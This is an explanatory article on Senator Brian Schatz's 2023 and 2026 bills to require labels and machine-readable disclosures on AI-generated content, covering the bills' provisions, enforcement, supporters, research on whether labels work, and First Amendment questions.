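# Senator Brian Schatz on labeling AI-generated content and AI disclosure rules

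## Why does Brian Schatz want AI-generated content labeled?

Brian Schatz, a Democrat, has represented Hawaii in the United States Senate since December 2012. On December 1, 2026, his Democratic colleagues unanimously elected him majority whip for the next Congress, which makes him the second-ranking Democrat in the chamber (Maui Now, *Schatz unanimously elected Majority Whip for 120th Congress, Senate’s second highest-ranking Democrat*, 2026). Maui Now has also described him as a senior member of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles consumer protection. The Senate referred both of his labeling bills to that committee.

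Schatz's case for labeling AI-generated content rests on an everyday worry that people can no longer trust their own eyes and ears. In July 2023 he and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the *AI Labeling Act of 2023*, which would have required AI developers to label what their systems produce. In June 2026 he introduced a rewritten version, the *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Nick Grube, 2026) reports that by that autumn he was also pressing for federal review of AI models before release.

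### The terms

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of existing material to produce new text, pictures, sound or video on request. "Deepfake" is a narrower term, which the Regulatory Transparency Project defined in *Deep Dive Episode 168* as realistic-looking fake media in which people say or do things they never said or did. The project added that deepfakes are not necessarily fraudulent, since artists, documentarians and filmmakers also use the technique.

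A visible label is a notice, which people can see or hear, that AI made the content. A machine-readable disclosure is information bound to the file that lets software identify it as AI-made. The 2026 bill would require both, and the machine-readable disclosure would record which system made the content and when, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026).

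Such information can sit in a file's metadata, the data that a file carries about itself, like the date and camera model on a photograph. Metadata is easy to write and easy to lose: a screenshot copies the picture and leaves the metadata behind. A watermark goes into the content itself, as a message that a detector can recover even after someone has altered the image or text. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the experts*, the computer scientist Florian Kerschbaum set two conditions for a useful one. People must have some way to test for it, and malicious actors must not be able to take it out. (Schatz tends to use "watermark" loosely, sometimes for a plain notice in the corner of a picture.)

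Content provenance is a record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. Genuine material can have provenance too, such as a photograph that the camera signs when it is taken. Provenance does not establish whether a claim is true. For example, someone can post an authentic photograph of a flood with accurate provenance but the wrong city in the caption.

### The floor speech of October 2023

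Schatz explained his reasons most fully on the Senate floor on October 24, 2023, three months after he introduced the first bill. His office published the text as *Schatz Calls For AI-Generated Content To Be Clearly Labeled To Combat Misinformation* and released a video the same day, *Schatz Explains the Importance of the AI Labeling Act* (2023).

Schatz began by saying that people assume information comes from its stated source and that a human created it. He said this assumption is so basic that nobody states it, and that AI now threatens it.

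The two assumptions here, that content has a human author and that it comes from its stated source, can be false independently of each other. A person can forge a letter, for example, and a company can publish an AI-written brochure under its own name. A notice that AI made something addresses only authorship, but most of the harms that Schatz went on to describe involve a false source.

He then acknowledged that deception, fraud and misinformation are old problems. But he argued that AI has made deception faster, easier and possible at a larger scale, because a con artist with generative tools needs only a few minutes to produce a scam or a lie. His case for singling out AI depends on this claim, since people have used ordinary photo-editing software to fake pictures for decades. Schatz supported the claim with examples but gave no figures.

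Schatz said the burden of identifying AI-generated content belongs "on the companies and not the consumers," because people should not have to double-check everything or read through code to learn whether AI made it. There is also an economic argument for this, though he did not spell it out. A developer can build a mark into its system once, while millions of viewers would each have to investigate for themselves, and most would do it badly. Nextgov's *Senate bill mandates disclosures on AI-made material* (2023) connected this part of the bill with the Biden administration's wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable for the safety of their AI.

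Schatz also argued that labels would help companies that use AI build trust in their content. He tied this to a broader complaint that polarization and misinformation had already caused a crisis of trust, which a flood of AI content would deepen. This argument about businesses is the least supported part of the speech. He gave no example of a company that had gained trust by labeling, and the benefit presumably depends on labels being common and accurate enough for audiences to rely on them.

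Finally, Schatz argued that Congress had waited too long to act in the past, citing foreign interference in elections, medical misinformation that led to deaths, and data breaches. This time, he wanted lawmakers to act before the harm occurred. He conceded that Congress had much to learn about AI and that no single measure would be enough, but said neither was a reason to delay a sensible first step.

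### What his examples show

Schatz insisted that the things he described had already happened. One was the false image of an explosion at the Pentagon. It spread in May 2023 and triggered a dip in the stock market, according to *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, the announcement of the later bill from the office of Sen. John Curtis. This case fits his argument about speed well because the damage came from people briefly believing the picture. A notice that stayed on the image could plausibly have kept some of them from believing it.

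Fake advertisements used the likeness of the actor Tom Hanks to sell products. They wrong both Hanks and the customers who trust him. A label would warn customers but give Hanks no say over the use of his face.

Schatz also described phone calls in which scammers use AI to copy the voice of a family member who has supposedly been kidnapped and needs money. People trust a familiar voice without thinking, and these calls reach one frightened listener in private. An AI label on a call would have to be audible, and a scammer has every reason to choose software that leaves it out. His remaining example was manipulated audio of elected officials saying things they never said.

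In every one of these cases somebody set out to deceive, and a person like that will not volunteer a label. This is the main reason to place the duty on companies, since a tool that marks everything it makes will also mark a con artist's material. That works only to the extent that con artists use tools whose makers comply, and fail to strip the marks afterward.

### Informing people and stopping fraud

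Schatz usually says he wants people to know what they are looking at and fewer of them to be cheated, though a label can achieve one of these aims without the other.

Schatz wants people to know when content is AI-generated, even if it causes no harm. In the speech, he treated this knowledge as something close to an entitlement. Kennedy's statement rested almost entirely on the same aim. He wanted consumers told whether what they read, see or hear is the product of AI, as Axios (2023) reported. The aim also explains some of the support for labeling. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the Writers Guild of America backed the 2023 bill, and a label has commercial value for their members even when nobody has been defrauded. When the 2026 bill came out, Tim Friedlander of the National Association of Voice Actors argued that disclosure preserves the value of human performance. Kauai Now's *Hawai‘i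 senator introduces measure that aims to provide digital transparency* listed help for Hawaii's artists and creators among the bill's purposes.

The claim that labels stop fraud is about their effects, so it can be wrong even if every label is accurate. Fraud could also be prevented without a visible label. For example, if a phone network could read a hidden mark and block a cloned voice before the phone rang, it would prevent a fraud without informing anyone.

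A label does little to reduce some harms. Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, interviewed Schatz for *Why Sen. Brian Schatz thinks child safety bills can trump the First Amendment*, an episode of the podcast *Decoder* released on January 30, 2024. Patel asked how a law could stop the fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift that were spreading on X that week. Schatz said he did not know how far that was technically possible. He mentioned mandatory watermarks and other disclosures, but suggested that a person still has a right not to appear in fake pornography, even if the corner of the picture says that AI made it.

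He called that a tough question and did not answer it at first. Later in the conversation, he partly answered it when asked whether federal law should ban using someone's image to show them doing something they never did. He said yes, but noted that he is not a constitutional lawyer. He would let people say that Brian Schatz is bad at his job, and he was unsure whether the law should cover a false report that he had said something. He thought Congress could act against a fabricated video of him saying it without violating the First Amendment.

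### Defending a small bill

In the same interview, Schatz gave his fullest defense of labels against the complaint that they do too little. He told Patel that he could not find anybody who disagreed with requiring a watermark on AI-generated material. But when colleagues see a bill advancing, he said, they want to add protections against fraud, catastrophic risk and threats to national security. His own proposal then looks too small to bother with, and nothing passes. He wanted Congress to start with what is easy, obvious and urgent.

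This is a sensible legislative tactic, but the reported unanimity is weaker evidence than he suggested. People can agree that AI content should carry a mark and still disagree about which content needs one, who must apply it, and what happens to someone who removes it.

In his October 2023 speech, Schatz urged Congress to get ahead of the technology. He qualified that three months later, saying that on some of the harder questions he wanted to "see a few more cards" before writing a statute. The two positions are consistent if labeling is one of the easy questions, as he plainly thought it was.

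Schatz described a cloned voice that asks a parent for bank details as "so scalable and so terrifying" that Congress had to act at once. But he acknowledged that such a call is already illegal because it is fraud, and then mentioned better tools for law enforcement. After a Commerce subcommittee held its hearing *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2024), he sent written questions to witnesses.

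Schatz was not sure that deepfakes would change votes at the margin. He told Patel that lying in politics is not new, and that although robocalls and social media change its scale, voters may see so much garbage that they tune it out. He had warned in a floor speech that misinformation would multiply, so this was a concession that more lies may not mean more people believe them.

Schatz's own criticism of privacy notices could also apply to AI labels. He said that notices about data use do little for consumers, because people click "I agree" without reading, and he preferred to give companies a duty not to use the data against their customers. The comparison is only partly fair, because a label takes much less time to read than a privacy notice. Still, if labels appear on a large share of what people scroll past, people may learn to ignore them just as thoroughly.

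### From "made by a human" to "real"

Schatz wants AI-generated content labeled so that people "aren't fooled or scammed." He gave this reason in a statement that Axios quoted in October 2023, which called for labels on "any content" made by AI. He repeated the sentence nearly word for word in *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), the three sponsors' June 25 announcement of their new bill, but changed "any content" to "any digital content."

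The other sentence changed more. On the Senate floor, he said that people deserve to know whether content "was made by a human or not." In the Curtis release, this became whether what they see and read online is "real or not." Kauai Now printed "real or original."

Whether content is real is a separate question from whether a human made it. A person can fake a photograph by hand, and an AI system can draw an accurate diagram of the heart. A label about AI origin directly answers the 2023 question but gives only a hint about the 2026 one. A viewer who sees no label might also conclude that a picture is real, which a labeling law cannot guarantee. The word "read" also goes beyond the bill, which requires labels on images, video and audio.

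The shift matters only a little. Schatz had already told Patel in January 2024 that a disclosure would clarify that something "is not real," so he has long used the two ideas interchangeably, and Curtis's 2026 statement kept the contrast between human and AI. Still, "real" better suits the aim of preventing fraud. It also suits the rewritten bill, which limits its labels to AI content that a reasonable person would mistake for something else.

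The examples hardly changed in those three years. The 2026 release again cited the Pentagon image and the cloned voices, but replaced the Hanks example with deepfake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, which millions of people viewed. Maui Now's *Schatz introduces AI-generated content transparency bill* likewise described the local concern as fake photographs and scam calls.

Warner made the newer argument that other jurisdictions were adopting labeling rules and the United States should catch up and then set the global standard. Schatz made a similar point in 2024 about technology law in general. He told Patel that if Congress is stuck, Europe and California should act, and that the resulting patchwork of laws might be the only thing that pushes technology companies to accept a federal law.

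## What would his 2023 and 2026 labeling bills require?

The 2023 bill would have required labels on almost everything that generative AI produces, including text. The 2026 bill covers only images, video and audio that people would take for content made without AI, but it puts more duties on companies. Providers of AI systems would have to make their systems' output detectable, large platforms would have to display the labels, and people who sell tools for stripping labels could face lawsuits. Congress has not passed either bill.

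### The 2023 bill

Schatz and Kennedy introduced S. 2691 on July 27, 2023, and announced it on October 24. The bill would require every AI-generated image, video or sound clip to carry a notice that people can see or hear. The file's metadata would also have to identify the content as AI-made, name the tool that made it, and give the date and time. The disclosure would have to be permanent or hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. AI-written text, including a chatbot's replies, would need a notice but no metadata.

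The bill covered only content that an AI system had substantially created or modified, and only if this materially changed what a reasonable person would take away from it. It would not cover an essay just because AI had corrected the spelling.

The bill defined a "clear and conspicuous" notice in detail. A video with sound needed both a visible and an audible notice. Visible notices had to stand out through their size, contrast, position and time on screen, while audible ones had to be loud and slow enough for a reasonable person to understand. The notice had to be plainly worded and impossible to avoid, and nothing else in the content could contradict it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could add further criteria.

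The bill relied on contracts to keep labels in place. Developers would have to forbid users and licensees from removing labels, make them certify that they would not, and cut off anyone they had reason to believe had done so. A company that licensed a model would have to do the same with its own users. A person who cropped the label out of a picture would break a contract and could lose an account, but would not violate the bill. This could work for a service that runs on the company's own computers, but a developer that has published its model for anyone to download cannot cut off the people who use it.

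The FTC would treat a missing label as a violation of a rule against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could seek civil penalties. The bill placed the labeling duty on each "generative artificial intelligence system," but the drafters presumably meant the company behind the system, since the FTC cannot penalize software.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, would set up a working group within 90 days. The group would then have a year to publish detection standards and advice to help social networks and other platforms identify AI-generated content, but the platforms would have no duties of their own.

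### What the 2026 bill covers

Schatz introduced S. 4915 with Curtis and Warner on June 24, 2026, and they announced it the next day. Curtis's office posted the bill's text. The U.S. Congress record of the official print lists the same length, 31 pages, and citations to the same parts of federal law.

The labeling duties apply to "covered AI-generated content," meaning images, video or audio that a generative AI system created or substantially modified. To be covered, the content must also meet two conditions. The AI must have materially added to, altered or removed the meaning a reasonable person would take from the content, and a reasonable person would have to believe that the content was not generated with AI.

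Here is how five cases would probably come out under each bill.

| Case | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic AI fake of a politician | Label | Label |
| Obvious cartoon made with AI | Label | Label only if viewers would believe it was made without AI |
| Photo lightly retouched with AI | No label | No label |
| AI-written article | Label | No label |
| Cloned voice | Label | Label if listeners would believe it was made without AI |

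The cartoon is the hardest case. The 2026 bill's belief test is about whether a reasonable person would think AI made the content, not whether they would think the scene really happened, so it can cover a cartoon that nobody would mistake for a photograph. A reasonable person could easily assume that a human illustrator drew a polished cartoon, and the cartoon would then need a label. It would not need one if it obviously looked like AI art.

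Light retouching, such as brightening a face or removing a speck of dust, falls outside both bills because it doesn't change the photo's meaning. Using the same software to remove a person from a picture of a meeting could change the meaning a great deal, in which case both bills would probably apply.

Both bills would require labels regardless of consent or harm, so a cloned voice would need one even if the speaker agreed to the cloning, as an actor might for an audiobook. The 2026 bill also has no specific exemption for parody or satire, so a realistic comic video of a senator would need a label if viewers would believe it was made without AI.

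The belief test could cover less content as people become more suspicious. If realistic AI video becomes so common that a reasonable viewer has no opinion about where a clip came from, that viewer no longer believes the clip was made without AI. The clip then arguably needs no label, even though the viewer would benefit from one. The definition would avoid this problem if it used the wording in the bill's instructions to a new working group, which describe content so realistic that a reasonable person "would not necessarily assume" that AI was involved.

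### The missing text label

The change for AI-written articles does not fit well with one supporter's statement about the bill. When the sponsors announced the 2026 bill, Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, said that readers deserve to know whether a human wrote what they are reading. In her statement, which Sen. John Curtis's office published, she also warned of a market flooded with "synthetic books and articles." The bill would not require a label on the text of AI-written books or articles, though it could require one on an AI-made book cover.

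The Authors Guild endorsed the 2023 bill, saying that consumers should know when they are reading something a machine generated. That bill covered text, so it fit the Guild's concern better than the 2026 bill does.

The Guild may see the new version as a first step. In April 2026 it backed another bill, the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026), Rasenberger described that bill as starting with audio and video and laying the groundwork for text standards. The 2026 labeling bill takes a similar approach, since its working group would make nonbinding recommendations on how to detect AI-written text and record its provenance.

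### What providers, platforms and chatbots would have to do

The 2026 bill gives providers four duties:

- They must embed a clear and conspicuous label in the content itself, so a caption next to a picture would not be enough.
- They must attach a machine-readable disclosure that identifies the content as AI-made and records the system, its version, and the date and time. It does not have to identify the user.
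- They must make sure that users and large platforms can detect the content without undue cost. If no widely available tool can do this, the provider must supply one.
- They must help large platforms meet their own obligations.

Content is exempt if a provider makes it solely for internal research and development and does not intend to release it. The FTC could also make exceptions, such as for trivial content.

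The 2026 bill keeps the phrase "clear and conspicuous" but drops the 2023 definition. The phrase would still have some meaning because the FTC already uses it in advertising cases. But the 2023 bill would have required an audible notice on an AI-generated song, while the 2026 bill does not specify whether a song needs a spoken announcement, a sound or something else. The 2026 bill also drops the requirement that labels be hard to remove, and the working group would only consider how to make them tamper-resistant.

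The 2026 bill does not define "provider" either. If a small company builds a photo app on a model it licenses from a large developer, either company or both could be the provider. The 2023 bill, by contrast, gave licensees their own duties. The 2026 bill also leaves unclear who must label a picture when someone downloads a free model and runs it on a home computer.

The bill would cover platforms that mainly let users share or search for content and that had either at least 10 million unique monthly users in the United States at some point in the past 12 months or more than $1.5 billion in gross revenue in their last tax year. These platforms would have to clearly identify covered content that carries a machine-readable disclosure. They could not remove or tamper with the disclosure, even when passing the content to another platform. They would also have to let users show others where their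 content came from.

This duty applies only when the content carries a disclosure. If someone removes the disclosure from a fake video before uploading it, the platform has no obligation to work out that AI made the video.

Platforms would also have to make a good-faith effort to counter the liar's dividend, which is the advantage a bad actor gains by falsely claiming that genuine content was made by AI. For example, a politician might dismiss an authentic recording as AI-generated. The FTC would recommend strategies to platforms.

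It is unclear whether music streaming services count as covered platforms. Music Business Worldwide noted that the bill does not name them, and a service that mainly distributes songs from record labels may not be a forum for sharing between users. The answer would affect a lot of music, since the streaming service Deezer reported in April 2026 that it was receiving about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of new uploads.

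Anyone who offers an AI chatbot to users would have to disclose clearly that it is a chatbot. The requirement would also cover automated accounts that post publicly. The disclosure identifies the system rather than each piece of text it produces, so a reply that someone copies into an email would not need a label.

The bill also has a drafting problem. It defines a chatbot as a kind of generative AI system, and a generative AI system as one that creates or modifies images, video or audio. Read literally, that leaves out a customer service bot that produces only text. The sponsors surely did not intend this, because the chatbot definition mentions textual conversation. The 2023 bill avoided the problem by including text in its definition of a generative AI system.

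### Fake labels and removal tools

The 2026 bill replaces the contract rules with three direct bans. It prohibits adding a disclosure or other provenance information that the person knows is false, if doing so is meant or likely to deceive someone. It also prohibits knowingly distributing, for financial benefit, covered content without its label or genuine content with an AI label. Finally, it prohibits making, importing or offering tools for removing or faking labels if the tools are designed and promoted for that purpose, have little other use and are promoted for it, or are knowingly marketed for it.

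None of the three bans appears to clearly cover someone who crops the label from a fake picture and posts it as a joke, because that person has added no false information, earned no money and sold no tool. Under the 2023 bill, the provider would at least have had to close that person's account.

Several groups are exempt from some or all of the bans. Researchers acting in good faith may remove or add labels to test how robust they are, and government agencies may remove or add them in lawful investigations, security work and intelligence. Nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions are exempt from the bans on false information and distribution, but not from the ban on tools. They can lose this exemption if they repeatedly and willfully break the rules for profit or to further other wrongdoing. Anyone may read the information in a disclosure.

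### Who could sue, and for how much

The FTC would enforce the duties of providers, platforms and chatbot operators. It could also create a safe harbor based on a set of technical standards. A provider or platform that followed the standards would count as complying with the bill's disclosure duties, without having to prove that its labels helped anyone.

The three bans have different enforcers. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and other authorized state officials could sue violators. A provider or covered platform could also sue if a violation involving its own system or service harmed it. Neither a parent who loses money to a scammer using a cloned voice nor the person whose voice was copied could sue under the bill, so they would have to rely on other laws.

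A court could order a violator to stop and could have the offending devices destroyed. It could also award damages under either of two formulas:

- up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer or service
- up to $25,000 for each violation

If someone running a business that strips AI labels did so 40 times, the maximum under the per-act formula would be $100,000 (40 × $2,500). If the same person had lost an earlier case under these bans within the previous three years, the court could triple that to $300,000.

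The other formula is harder to apply because the bill does not specify how to count violations. If all 40 acts together count as one violation, the maximum is $25,000, and the per-act formula gives more whenever there are more than 10 acts. If each act is a separate violation, the maximum is $1 million. The first reading seems more natural because the per-act formula sets damages "for each violation" by counting acts, which suggests that one violation can include several acts.

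These figures are maximums, and a court could waive the damages entirely for someone who had no reason to know that the conduct was illegal.

### When the standards would arrive

The 2026 bill would give NIST 90 days after enactment to set up the working group, which would then have a year to publish its standards. The standards would therefore be due about 15 months after enactment. A report to Congress would follow within 180 days, and the group would then disband.

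The 2023 bill had nearly the same timetable, but its labels did not depend on the group's work. The 2026 bill requires each machine-readable disclosure to conform to, or work with, standards from the FTC and the working group. It sets no later start date for the labeling duties, so they would apply from enactment. For more than a year, providers might have to meet standards that did not exist yet. The FTC could issue safe harbor standards sooner, but the bill does not require it to issue any. Tying the start date to the publication of the standards would fix this.

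### Supporters and status

Sen. Mark Warner's office listed 15 endorsers for the 2026 bill. Four are unions or union bodies: SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America East, the stage employees' union IATSE, and the AFL-CIO's Department for Professional Employees. Six represent creators: the Authors Guild, the National Association of Voice Actors, the American Society for Collective Rights Licensing, Music Creators North America, the Society of Composers and Lyricists, and the Songwriters Guild of America. The other five are consumer and public interest groups: Common Cause, Consumer Action, the Consumer Federation of America, the National Consumers League, and Public Citizen. No AI developer or social media company is on the list, although these companies would have to do most of the labeling.

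The 2023 bill had a House companion, H.R. 6466, which Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced on November 21, 2023. The U.S. Congress sponsor list also includes Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, and Rebecca "Mikie" Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat. Kean was responding to reports that students at Westfield High School in New Jersey had used AI to make fake pornographic images of other students, according to his office's *Kean Introduces Bill to Provide More Transparency on AI-Generated Content* (2023).

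Neither version left committee. The U.S. Congress record for S. 2691 shows one action, its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Schatz introduced it. The House bill reached a subcommittee on November 24, 2023, and its record lists no major action after that. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

On July 1, 2026, Kean joined Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Sam Liccardo in announcing a narrower proposal, the Spot the Fakes Act, which would require a label in the metadata of all AI-generated content. The FTC would set the format with NIST, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Legislation to Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026). The announcement did not present the act as a companion to Schatz's bill.

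S. 4915 was still in the Commerce Committee in August 2026, with no hearings or other committee work on record, according to *S. 4915 (119th)* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. The bill will expire too unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it expires, Schatz would have to introduce it again under a new number.

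## Would mandatory labels work, and would courts allow them?

A federal mandate would probably result in labels on far more AI content than platforms label voluntarily. But experiments suggest that labels change beliefs only slightly, and a careful scammer could avoid them. The machine-readable disclosure seems more likely to survive a court challenge than the visible label, which would be most vulnerable when applied to political satire.

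### Do labels reach viewers?

Large platforms have promised since 2024 to label AI-made images and videos. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested that promise in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled only 169 of them (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

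Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Both audits measured what happened to the auditors' own uploads. AI Forensics instead examined search results, and reported that about half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery had a label. On Instagram the figure was 23%, based on only 13 posts. TikTok's detection systems have labeled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. That total doesn't show what share of TikTok's AI videos has a label.

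The failures had different causes. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled every item from OpenAI's tools in the March audit. But Meta did not seem to be attaching the industry's standard metadata to what people made on its meta.ai site, so other platforms had no such metadata to read.

This is the problem the 2026 bill handles best. Its disclosure duty for providers would address Meta's missing metadata, and its display duty would address platforms that ignore the metadata they receive. The OpenAI result suggests that platforms can meet the display duty when the metadata is present.

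The bill does less to prevent disclosures from being lost as content is shared. Many companies use a metadata standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which stores a cryptographically signed record of the tool used and the editing history. But Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues explain in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) that platforms that do not support the standard may strip this record. The bill would prohibit covered platforms from removing disclosures, but the ban would not apply to smaller sites or phone software. The bill's working group would only consider how to keep disclosures intact across devices and operating systems.

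Unlike metadata, a watermark can survive a screenshot, but it still needs a working detector. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled five of the six. The bill would require a provider to supply a detection tool if no widely available one exists, and the working group would set criteria for accuracy. Neither step would make the watermark itself more durable, and someone trying to destroy it may succeed even if it withstands ordinary resizing.

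### Do labels change what people believe?

Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. The posts combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw some labels in the wrong place.

Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. If the same difference held for a false post that a million people saw, about 28,000 fewer people would believe it. That reduction is worth having, but it is far from the protection Schatz describes.

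People who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. They seemed to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false, rather than looking harder at the claim. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though that result was barely statistically significant.

The harm to true posts may be rare for now. The researchers could not find enough real examples of true claims with realistic AI images, so they rewrote captions to create them. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that, in two experiments with 11,044 people, labels made people less willing to believe and share political news posts, even when the claims were true.

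Labels can also affect how people judge images without them. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI images, and asked whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09, while seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabeled images by 0.019.

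That second effect may be less harmful than it sounds, because more trust in genuine photographs is a benefit, and the effect was clearer for those (0.024) than for unlabeled AI images (0.011, which could be chance). However, the study was too small to show that the effect differs between the two kinds of image.

The wording of a label may matter too. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found that "Manipulated" reduced belief about twice as much as "AI-generated" did, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues. The bill requires the weaker kind of label, about AI origin. It could hardly require the stronger kind, because plenty of AI content is harmless.

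People may also believe a label and still be persuaded by the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero, even though nearly everyone believed the label.

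This is a fairly weak objection to Schatz's bill. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument is still sound if a machine wrote it. They also called the model an "expert", which is more flattering than a plain AI label. The messages were text, which the 2026 bill does not cover.

The evidence on political images conflicts. In the two experiments reported in *It Works When It Works*, labels made people aware of AI's involvement but did not change whether they thought the content was true. So there is better evidence that labels would achieve Schatz's aim of informing people than his aim of keeping them from being fooled.

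The bill partly addresses the side effects in two ways. Platforms would have to let users show where their content came from, which could help genuine photographs stand out. The working group would also study how labels affect consumers and how to avoid overwhelming them. But the labeling duties would start at enactment, before the group finished that research.

### Would labels stop fraud?

None of these experiments measured money lost to scams. The closest evidence comes from the fake confessions in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). In two of its three experiments, Americans watched a deepfake video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The table shows the averages from the second experiment.

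| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, warning that this video was fake | 0.62 |
| Video with the confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's influence, calculated as (2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29). Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so this is a rough estimate. Some participants may also have treated the video as part of the fictional story, even after the warning.

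Partial doubt could be enough to stop a scam. A father who suspects that his daughter's voice is fake may hang up and call her. But a general warning worked nearly as well here as a warning about the particular video, which suggests that public education could have some of the same effect.

False warnings can also do harm. When the researchers told participants that a genuine video of the confession was a deepfake, the guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. The drop in their third experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance. The bill addresses this by banning people from knowingly adding false disclosures, though it would not punish an honest mistake.

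The biggest gap is that a scammer can download a free model that adds no label and run it at home.

The 2026 bill has several clauses that might apply, but none closes the gap:

- **The labeling duty** applies to the provider, which the bill does not define. If the original developer is the provider, it could build in a label, but it could not make sure that everyone who downloads the model keeps it. If the scammer is the provider, the duty falls on someone who is already breaking the law.
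- **The ban on removal tools** could reach a business that sells software for stripping labels. It is less clear that it covers a model that never added labels in the first place.
- **The platform duty** would not apply to an unmarked fake.

Cloned-voice calls are harder still, because a phone network is not a covered platform and a call does not transmit an audio file's metadata.

Labels could still stop some fraud by careless scammers. Many scammers presumably use the most convenient apps, and a mandate would make those apps less useful to them. The sponsors' announcement gave no estimate of how many scammers that would affect.

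### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. When a law requires people to deliver a particular message, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail that test.

Courts apply a more lenient test to some commercial disclosure requirements. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" services to disclose that clients who lost might still owe costs. Under this test, the government may require disclosure of purely factual, uncontroversial information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

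The Court showed the limits of that test in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), a case about notices that California required at pregnancy centers. Licensed centers had to tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion, that the centers opposed. The Court held that Zauderer did not apply, because the notice was not about the centers' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. It also ruled against a notice that unlicensed centers could have to provide in as many as 13 languages, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm.

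The case for Schatz's bill is that an AI label is a neutral, factual statement about the provider's own product, like a country-of-origin label. In American Meat Institute v. USDA (2014), the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a requirement for country-of-origin labels on meat and accepted that the government can require disclosures for reasons other than preventing deception. The chatbot notice fits this reasoning especially well.

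The case against the bill is that Zauderer was about advertising, and someone who uses an AI tool to make a political image is not advertising the tool. The bill would embed a government-required notice in that person's work, which a court could treat as compelled political speech and review under strict scrutiny.

Christopher Kohls, who posts parody videos as "Mr. Reagan", challenged AB 2839, a California law that let recipients of "materially deceptive" election content sue over it. The law exempted parody only if it carried a disclaimer, which would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, partly because he thought it probably compelled speech unlawfully.

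Mendez struck down the whole law in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, but found that the law was vague, did not use the least restrictive means, and discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. For example, it punished deceptive content that could harm a candidate but not deceptive content that could help one.

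Most of those objections don't apply to Schatz's bill, which covers every topic and viewpoint and allows any image that has a label. The objection to the disclaimer does apply, because the bill has no exemption for parody and requires a "clear and conspicuous" label without limiting how much of the picture the label may cover.

One of the bill's bans could also put a satirist in Kohls's position. It prohibits knowingly distributing covered content without its label for financial benefit, even without intent to deceive, so a comedian who earned advertising money from an unlabeled AI parody could be sued. The bill tells courts not to impose prior restraints on protected speech in lawsuits over the bans, but that limits injunctions and does not exempt anyone from labeling.

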